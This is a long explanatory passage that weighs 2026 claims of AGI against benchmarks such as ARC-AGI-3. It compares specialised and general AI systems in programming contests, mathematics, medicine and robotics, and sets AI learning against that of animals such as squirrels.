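Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's release as the start of "the AGI era" and added, "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentions that Huang had said much the same in the spring. Every leading model was then scoring below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, so he cannot have based his claim on those results.

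OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the evidence for AGI in that sense was much weaker. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Completing 41.4% of assignments would be too little for an office worker, but without human results on the same tasks it is hard to say how far below people Astra is.

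The testing firm Artificial Analysis also got mixed results, according to TNW. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as the model it replaced. It made up answers less often and was better at long pieces of knowledge work, but it was worse at banking support, reasoning over long documents and a set of tasks weighted by economic value. If general intelligence had suddenly arrived, one would expect Astra to have improved on nearly everything.

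Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. He had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, making a Nobel-worthy discovery and turning written mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

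The list is a better test of breadth than any single benchmark because its tasks have so little in common. There is a reasonable case that Astra can do some of them. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, and Astra put OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, into checkable form. But as AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model had found that solution, and what several systems can do together is not evidence that any one of them is general. One weakness of the list is that hardly any human could both write a prize-winning book and make a Nobel-worthy discovery, so a machine could fail at those tasks and still be as general as most people.

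ARC Prize, the foundation that designed the games, was more cautious than the companies. In the spring, Chollet had said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. When scores did rise rapidly, the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its other co-founder, Mike Knoop, said that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking. These positions are consistent because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games are a small sample of human skills. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

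Critics could fairly complain that the foundation will always have another test. Its stated goal is to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it has to replace each test that AI solves. A series like this can show that AI is not yet general for as long as anyone can devise a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. If the designers ran out of such tests, that would be very strong evidence that AI is general, but not proof.

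### Closed games and open-ended work

A low test score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. Models scored below 1% on learning new games in the spring, partly because the harness discarded their reasoning. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score without any change to the model. The settings do not explain all of the improvement, since scores on the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. Before concluding that AI lacks an ability, testers should therefore check what the system could remember and which tools it had.

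A high score is evidence only about tasks of the same kind. The ARC games have no instructions, but they are simple in other ways. Nothing moves while the player thinks. There are at most seven kinds of action, and the player can often undo a mistake. No one else is involved, and it is clear when the player has won a level. The technical report noted in March that AI reasoning works best where answers can be checked exactly, as they also can in mathematics and programming. The fastest progress of 2026 has been in these areas.

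In much human work, feedback is slow or incomplete and goals are unclear. A manager who hires someone may not learn for a year whether it was a good decision, and will never find out how the other candidates would have done. Colleagues change their minds, and what a client asks for may not be what the client needs. Test designers tend to leave out such situations because they cannot score them reliably. OSWorld and AutomationBench are closer to ordinary jobs than games are, and Astra's lower scores on them suggest that success at games carries over only partly to such work.

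ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities its games test, but its instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model only has to discover what the designer meant by winning. A hungry, tired or frightened mammal has to choose between aims that no designer gave it for that situation. None of these tests measures this ability to choose, and Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skill.

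The ARC-AGI-3 games also don't measure lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and the adapter only has to preserve Astra's reasoning until the game ends. Hendrycks and colleagues ask what a system remembers from yesterday or last weekend. A model could score 100% on the games and zero on those questions, because learning a game's rules is a different ability from remembering them a week later.

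## Experiments that set specialised systems against general ones

General-purpose models did well in 2026 on puzzles, games and mathematics, but someone who needs one job done may still be better off with a system built for that job. The theoretical case for specialisation could not settle this question, because the answer depends on how much the tasks have in common. Programmers, mathematicians and doctors have tried to answer it by experiment.

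An ideal experiment would train a copy of a general model for a single field, then give the original and the copy the same unseen questions, tools and computing power. Few well-known contests come close to this. Usually the general model is newer and larger than the specialist, or the specialist gets thousands of attempts while the general model gets one.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school pupils. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and a contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system with a later general model on the 2024 problems.

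The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with further training in programming. Engineers also gave it a hand-built contest strategy:

1. The system split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each one.
2. The model wrote test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
3. A formula that engineers had tuned on earlier years' problems ranked the groups, with penalties for programs that failed tests.
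4. The system submitted the top-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system competed live and scored 213 points, roughly the level of the median contestant. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so its strategy for choosing submissions added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no strategy, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, because it often wrote good programs that its strategy failed to select.

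The general model, o3, had no such strategy. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, had it write 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 396. During training it had learned some of the tricks that engineers built into o1-ioi by hand, such as writing a slow but simple program and checking its faster one against the results. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached a rating of 1,673. Extra training and the contest strategy raised this to 2,214, and o3 reached 2,724 without the strategy.

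OpenAI concludes that large-scale general training made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. That is true of this contest, but o3 was also trained with much more computing power. A fairer test would have given o3 the strategy too. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest took place, and a search found no leaked problems.

Nvidia's researchers have since shown that such strategies still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's large Nemotron model specifically for programming contests. They ran it during IOI 2026,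 unofficially but under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

This is the best recent result for a specialised system, but most of the gain came from repeated attempts. The model writes up to 200 programs per problem, submits ten varied ones and uses their scores to write the next batch. On the 2025 problems, special training raised the score for a single attempt from 45.5% to 50.7%, and five rounds of this procedure raised it to 84%. For the 2026 contest, the researchers trained the model on solutions by GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That brought its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems to 59.4%, but the general model still scored higher, at 66.0%. GLM-5.2 might have beaten the 2026 record with the same procedure and the same peak of 760 Nvidia processors.

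### Mathematical olympiads

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that the company entered in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO has six problems, worth seven points each. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The two systems solved four problems, but neither of the two in combinatorics, and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

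A year later, language models did better without Lean. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs within the students' time limit and scored 35. OpenAI's experimental reasoning model got the same score, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs.

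The two years' entries were less different than many people assume when they read this as a victory of general systems over narrow ones. The 2024 systems had general parts. A version of Gemini had translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training, and AlphaProof learned by the same method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. The 2025 Gemini had extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions to consult and some tips on IMO problems. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, a DeepMind researcher said that Deep Think could get the same score without the IMO material. But it would still have had the extra training, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests so that they cannot have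 seen the answers, also found that the models it tested scored below 40%.

Deep Think's success at other tasks is the better evidence that it was general. Breuer (2025) reports that in September 2025 an advanced version reached gold level at the world finals of a university programming contest and solved a problem that no human team solved.

By 2026 the olympiad was too easy to rank the best systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports perfect scores for models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. An investor who ran the problems privately also gave full marks to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot and to Axiom Math's specialised system.

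| Year | System | How specialised it was | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Built for mathematics, with some general parts | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model with extra mathematical training and tips | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General, according to OpenAI | 35 |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron | General model trained further for olympiad mathematics | 30 |
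| 2026 | GLM 5.2 | General, in two different harnesses | 20.7 and 32.0 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 42 |
| 2026 | Axiom Math's system | Built for mathematics | 42 |

Nvidia's score is official and comes from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The two scores for GLM 5.2 come from *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which ran several models in their makers' coding agents and in a harness called AutoFyn. Changing the harness moved GLM 5.2 from below Nvidia's specialised model to above it, so a ten-point gap between two systems may have nothing to do with specialisation. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both harnesses.

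In formal proof, a specialised system far outscored general models, though not under equal conditions. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 rankings for PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems taken from an American university contest, which systems must solve in Lean. The specialised Aleph Prover had solved 668, while the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had solved three and one. The general models were a year old and had one attempt per problem, whereas Aleph Prover's attempts cost an average of $68 per problem.

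Specialised systems lost their lead once people gave general models a comparable set-up. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model solves a problem, reviews the attempt, records what it has learned and checks the proof. The workflow solved all 672 problems. On Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, GPT-5.6 proved 112 out of 304 alone and 251 with the workflow, compared with 156 for the specialised Seed-Prover. The workflow also reached the 2026 gold-medal thresholds in physics, chemistry and programming, which a theorem prover could not attempt. On the 2025 Putnam exam, the two kinds of system tied. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its specialised prover solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time, and *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports the same score for what its developers call a general agent system.

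### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was about half financial. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. On questions that require arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was better at labelling the names of people, companies and places. GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power, so the comparison does not show that specialised models are a waste of money, as people often claim. The financial text may have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to make up for the difference in computing power.

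The current dispute is about medicine, where doctors can choose between general chatbots and clinical tools such as OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a June 2026 study in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on two public sets of test questions, where a panel of AI models graded the answers, and on 100 questions from physicians, where 12 physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

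OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected, as peer reviewers had, that the general models might have trained on the public questions and answers. It also accused the researchers of failing to disclose a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software for a competing product. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. The first objection does not apply to the physicians' questions, but there were only 100 of them and they came from a hospital's own version of ChatGPT.

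*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result the same month. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, each working within their own speciality. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and tied in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

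This study also has an obvious weakness. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although outside researchers agreed the plan and analysed the data. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence still did best when Feng and colleagues tried questions from HealthBench, one of the public sets in the NYU study, so the studies do not disagree simply because each kind of system does better on questions from its own users. AI graders do not explain the disagreement either, since those that Feng and colleagues tried generally rated OpenEvidence best, as the physicians did. The remaining possible explanations are the different versions of the products and the method of grading. NYU's physicians scored each answer separately, while Feng's compared two side by side.

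Smaller studies are just as divided. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians at several hospitals preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, and general models between 5.6 and 7.8. None of these comparisons measured whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for difficult cases, which seems sensible given the evidence.

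### The same model with and without special training

Comparisons between a specialised model and the general model it came from are less famous but more informative, because the two models are the same size and share much of their training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% relative to their originals. *Medmarks* (2026) also found gains on most of its medical datasets. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models critically appraise scientific articles, mostly found no significant difference.

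Special training often helps, but a better general model can still outperform a specialised one. In the first of these studies, Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, GPT-5.2, also a general model, scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. If a hospital commissions a specialised model, a general one may overtake it within a year, much as o3 overtook o1-ioi. The hospital could then train the newer model in the same way, which would probably improve it somewhat.

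Small models appear to gain the most from specialised training. Ficek and colleagues' compact Nemotron model uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time, while their large one uses 55 billion. Specialised training raised the compact model's single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 48.5%, higher than the large model scored before its own specialised training. The large model gained much less, though it also received less of this training.

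### Chess, proteins, weather and tools

Chess is the oldest example of a field where nobody would think of replacing the specialised system with a language model. Since the 1950s, most chess programs have used a search function to look ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function to score each resulting position (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). A modern engine evaluates millions of positions a second. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for general models held by Google's Kaggle website, but Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, which is weak club level. The chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3,500. General models have improved a great deal since then, but a model that reasons in words examines positions far more slowly than an engine, so it would need much better judgement to compensate.

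AlphaFold and weather models lead for a different reason, which is that they learn from data other than language. AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured in laboratories over several decades. GraphCast, a DeepMind model that Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, learned from about 40 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The conventional forecast came from a physical simulation of the atmosphere, so the comparison did not test GraphCast against general AI. The result shows that a narrow system can be the best available, but not that a general one could never match it.

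A general agent does not need to match these systems, because it can run them. It can call Stockfish for a chess move or AlphaFold for a protein's shape. Such a combination is both general and specialised, so to count its success for either side we need to know which part solved the problem. Most of the credit goes to the language model in the Lean contests, where it produces the proof and Lean only checks it, but the credit goes to Stockfish when an agent simply copies its move. Testing the model without the tool shows how much it can do alone, but the result can be misleading, as it would be for an accountant tested without a spreadsheet.

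Sceptics who expect AI to remain application-specific can fairly cite these fields as evidence. Their argument is much weaker for work that people do in words, formulas or code, because the leading specialised systems there are mostly general models with further training or extra software. These systems get most of their ability from the underlying general model.

### The cost argument for small models

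Even where a large general model is better at a job, it may be too expensive. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia argued that much of an agent's work consists of narrow, repetitive steps, such as turning a request into a command or filling in a form. They estimated that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a thirtieth and a tenth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three open-source agents, they estimated that small specialised models could handle between 40% and 70% of the agents' calls to large models. They recommended that developers record an agent's calls, sort them into types and train a small model for each common type.

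The savings could be large. If 60% of an agent's calls go to a model that costs a twentieth as much, and all calls are about the same length, the bill falls to 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 43% of the original. The agent can still save money when the small model makes mistakes, as long as it notices them. If the small model tries every call and fails on 30%, and the large model redoes those, the total cost is 0.05 + 0.30, or 35% of the cost of using the large model alone.

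Unnoticed mistakes are more serious because they accumulate, as in LeCun's calculation about long answers. In a ten-step job, a drop from 99% to 97% accuracy per step lowers the chance of getting the whole job right from about 90% to 74%. The price of large models also keeps falling, while a company with a dozen small ones has to test and maintain them all. Specialised systems are not always cheaper, either. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than the plain language models but processed more than ten times as much text.

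The argument for small models is strongest for work that is frequent, stable and easy to check. When a form or procedure changes, someone has to notice that the small model no longer fits and retrain it, whereas a large model may need only a new instruction.

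## Tests that compare AI with animals

Tests of adult human ability consist mostly of words, numbers and images, and the tester usually supplies the goal. A squirrel has no language, and nobody sets its tasks. It decides whether to go on feeding or run from a noise, judges whether a branch will hold, and keeps learning all its life. A machine could match an educated adult on these tests and still be far worse than a squirrel at the things a squirrel does.

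This is another example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought abstract reasoning feels harder to people only because it evolved so recently. Patel gives a newer example in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview. He says that AI systems, unlike all mammals, don't keep learning from experience, yet they solve hard mathematics problems that almost no animal can.

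### The Animal-AI Testbed

Researchers who study animal minds already test these abilities by hiding food to see whether an animal will look for it, or by putting food behind a barrier so that the animal must take a detour. The Animal-AI Testbed turns such experiments into a computer game. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) describes the player as a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. Green and yellow balls are food, and larger ones are worth more points. If the player touches a red ball or a red patch of floor, it loses points and the game ends. The player also loses points as time passes.

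The 300 tests come in three versions each, making 900 tasks, which are divided into ten levels of 90. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) presents a version of the test environment with a four-legged player and describes what each level is for.

| Level | What the player must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Fetch food when nothing else is in the arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the more rewarding option |
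| 3. Obstacles | Explore and get past walls, ramps and tunnels |
| 4. Avoidance | Keep away from harmful areas |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Use simple physics and remember places already visited |
| 6. Robustness | Solve a familiar problem that looks different |
| 7. Internal models | Find the way after the lights go out |
| 8. Object permanence | Remember food that has gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity | Pick the area with the most food, with only one choice |
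| 10. Causal reasoning | Use an object to reach the food |

More than 60 entrants competed in 2019 to build agents for these tasks without seeing them in advance. The leading agents used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that bring reward. Other researchers later gave 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to 59 children aged six to ten. According to Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, the best agents did significantly worse than a child at everything except fetching food, finding the way in the dark and judging quantity. No animals took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show how the agents would have done against an animal such as a squirrel.

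Mecattaf and colleagues tested three LLMs from 2024 in the same arena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture, wrote a short script of moves and turns, and then received another picture. The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and occasionally succeeded in a few later ones. They never beat the top ten competition agents, and the children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

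The controls caused some of this gap. A model that turned around saw nothing during the turn, so it could miss food beside it. It could write at most 30 scripts per task and started each task afresh, while a child could improve over all 40 tasks. The researchers told the models what to collect, whereas an animal looks for food because it is hungry. The testbed doesn't measure whether a player would want anything without being told.

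### Language models in control of robots

The LLMs in that experiment are now long out of date. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine current ones control a more demanding body, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial jobs and could save instructions for itself. It was then scored in unfamiliar scenes, with different layouts and lighting (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

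All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts and had perfect results with a toy piano and an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models racked only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

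Moravec's paradox still fits models that can solve research mathematics but cannot load a washing machine. It needs updating, though, because navigating a cluttered room, once one of the hard skills, is now one of the easier ones. Most of the remaining difficulty is in handling objects. Anthropic found something similar when it had Claude models control robots. With low-level control of an arm, newer models were better at reaching and grasping, but none completed more than 5.5% of whole tasks. They did better when they could call on a policy, a program already trained to turn camera images into movements.

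Better control software also helps. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. When it could adjust its speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response between them, it succeeded in all ten and took four minutes. The average processing cost fell from $164 to $13. Poor controls can therefore hide a model's ability, as the harness did in ARC-AGI-3. Even with the better controls, though, Astra was so slow that few mammals could survive at its speed.

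### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robotics companies mostly rely on much faster models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Videos of their robots are easy to misread. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, pointed out in April 2025 that even impressive demonstrations usually take place in the setting where the developers collected their data, or one very like it. The roboticist Benjie Holson warns in IEEE Spectrum that folding laundry suits current techniques, so a robot that can do it may not be able to do other chores.

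In September 2025 Holson set roboticists 15 challenges, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt, and expected them to remain unsolved for years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months by fine-tuning its latest model for the tasks. This is strong evidence of how fast engineers can now teach a robot a difficult chore, but much weaker evidence of what a robot can do without preparation. The same caution applies to the 99% average success rate that the company Generalist announced for some tasks in April 2026 (The Robot Report, *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*, 2026).

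The most careful test of unprepared robots came from the company Figure, which took a humanoid to 30 rented homes in September 2026. Its earlier model could unload a dishwasher, but depended on data from the places where the robot would work. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for the new one, Helix 2.5:

- Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training for these chores.
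- Each chore had one fixed version of the model, which the engineers could not adjust between homes.
- The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners met within an inch, or make a bed, all within time limits.
- An unfinished chore counted as a failure, and so did any run in which a person stepped in for safety.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, at three chores in new homes with new objects, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Figure had already taught the robot these chores elsewhere. Another version had the same training for the chores but was not trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. It succeeded about 9% of the time.

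Robots do better when they mainly have to move around. In November 2026 Apple reported on HALO, a system that controls a Chinese-made humanoid robot. The robot can walk to a chair and sit down, squeeze sideways through a half-open door or crawl under a table. *Apple umieścił Maca mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in real interiors it had never seen, after training in 1,000 computer-generated homes.

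Other researchers have measured how much performance drops when conditions change. *SWAM* (2026) compared clean simulated scenes with harder, less familiar ones. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) used real robots and changed the individual robot, the workspace or the positions of the objects. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) transferred a model to robots it had not been trained on.

| System | Task | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
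|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | Moving through real interiors | Not reported | 91% |
| SWAM | 50 simulated handling tasks | 88% | 62% |
| Helix 2.5 | Three chores in 30 homes | Not reported | 56% |
| RhinoVLA | Folding towels | 67% | 43% |
| RhinoVLA | Other real-robot handling | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | Handling with unfamiliar robots | Not reported | 24% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by comparing rows, but the drops within a row are large. High scores on standard benchmarks can hide these drops. Qwen's model scored 94% on the hard setting of RoboTwin, the benchmark that *SWAM* used, and its developers warn that such scores do not reliably distinguish generalisation from matching patterns seen in training.

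Unfamiliar tasks are harder still. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which nobody had taught it to do, although its training data contained a little about air fryers, including two episodes in which a robot closed one. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after several rounds of coaching the engineers could train it to give itself the instructions. The same model also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though it had no data on folding with them. It succeeded as often as skilled human operators did on their first try with those arms.

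These results are well beyond what robots could do a few years ago, and the air fryer result is a modest example of recombining skills, which sceptics say machines can't do. But the robots are much less dependable than animals are at what animals do. A squirrel that missed 44% of its jumps would soon die, although squirrels can't do household tasks such as making a bed. People also still do much of the adapting. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can book a remote human expert for jobs the robot has not learned.

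### How much data and energy learning takes

Mammals learn from far less data than today's leading models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word-pieces, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 146 million by age 20, so the models trained on more than 70,000 times as many words.

A squirrel uses no language, so video is a better comparison. Леви reports that Figure adds about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, which comes to about 50,000 hours a day. A squirrel that is awake for twelve hours a day has about 22,000 waking hours in five years, so Index gains more than twice that many hours of video every day. An hour of the squirrel's experience is more useful, because the squirrel sees the results of its own actions instead of watching someone else's.

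Some robots need less training data. HALO's training set contained about 300 hours of movement, roughly the time a squirrel is awake in 25 days. But a computer generated those movements with algorithms that engineers had designed, and another program removed bad ones, such as those in which a foot went through the floor. The work took 250 Nvidia processors 48 hours. The number of hours of data doesn't measure the knowledge that people had already put into the generator.

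Training a large AI model also takes far more energy than running a brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. A squirrel's brain, which weighs a few grams, needs well under one watt. Meta reported using about 31 million processor-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on chips rated at 700 watts. That is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, or 6,000 times what the human brain uses in 20 years.

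Copying and evolution make the energy comparison less lopsided. Every mammal has to learn for itself, whereas a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Divided among a million users, the energy used to train Llama comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in six or seven weeks, though running the model takes more energy. The figures for the brain also leave out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce the brain.

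Seth suggested that some abilities, including learning from little data, might depend on living matter. Training a model takes vastly more data than raising a mammal, but a trained model can learn some things quickly. Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than the median person to master most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

### Learning that lasts

Astra learned from those games without any change to its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Developers usually fix the weights before release. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel compares them with the temporary memory that holds the text a model is reading. Training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in its weights for each word-piece of training text. The model's temporary memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each word-piece it reads, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy, a founding member of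 OpenAI, likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the temporary memory to what a person has in mind at the moment.

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) is an interview with two researchers who founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on models that keep learning after release. Javed explains that if a network adjusts all its weights to fit one new example, it damages what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The software company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users of its programming tool and updating the model on a large batch. This is a form of continual learning, but a user cannot teach their own copy something that only they need.

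Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the problem can be solved. He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the network would learn to set. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrived, so old knowledge would survive. Networks also gradually lose the ability to learn, because ordinary training starts from random weights and slowly uses up their variety. An algorithm called continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding units with random weights, and training then determines which are useful. Javed thinks developers could not apply these methods to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from the start.

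Robots have made some progress by more conventional means. Physical Intelligence's research includes a model from November 2025 that improves with practice through reinforcement learning, and a method from March 2026 that improves precise movements using a few hours of data. That month, the company also gave its robots memory for tasks lasting more than ten minutes. In such work, engineers still choose what the robot practises and when. Javed gives a more demanding example of what mammals can do. Some people lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

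### Squirrels and ghosts

Sutton thinks these gaps come from starting in the wrong place. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to explaining human intelligence, and he called language a thin veneer. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says a learner needs a goal to tell whether an action was good. Animals act, see what happens and adjust. Nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes or a squirrel which muscles to contract. An LLM learns what a person would say, which Sutton argues is not a model of what will happen in the world.

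Patel objected that people owe much of their success to imitation. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed, but regarded imitation as a small addition to learning by trial and error.

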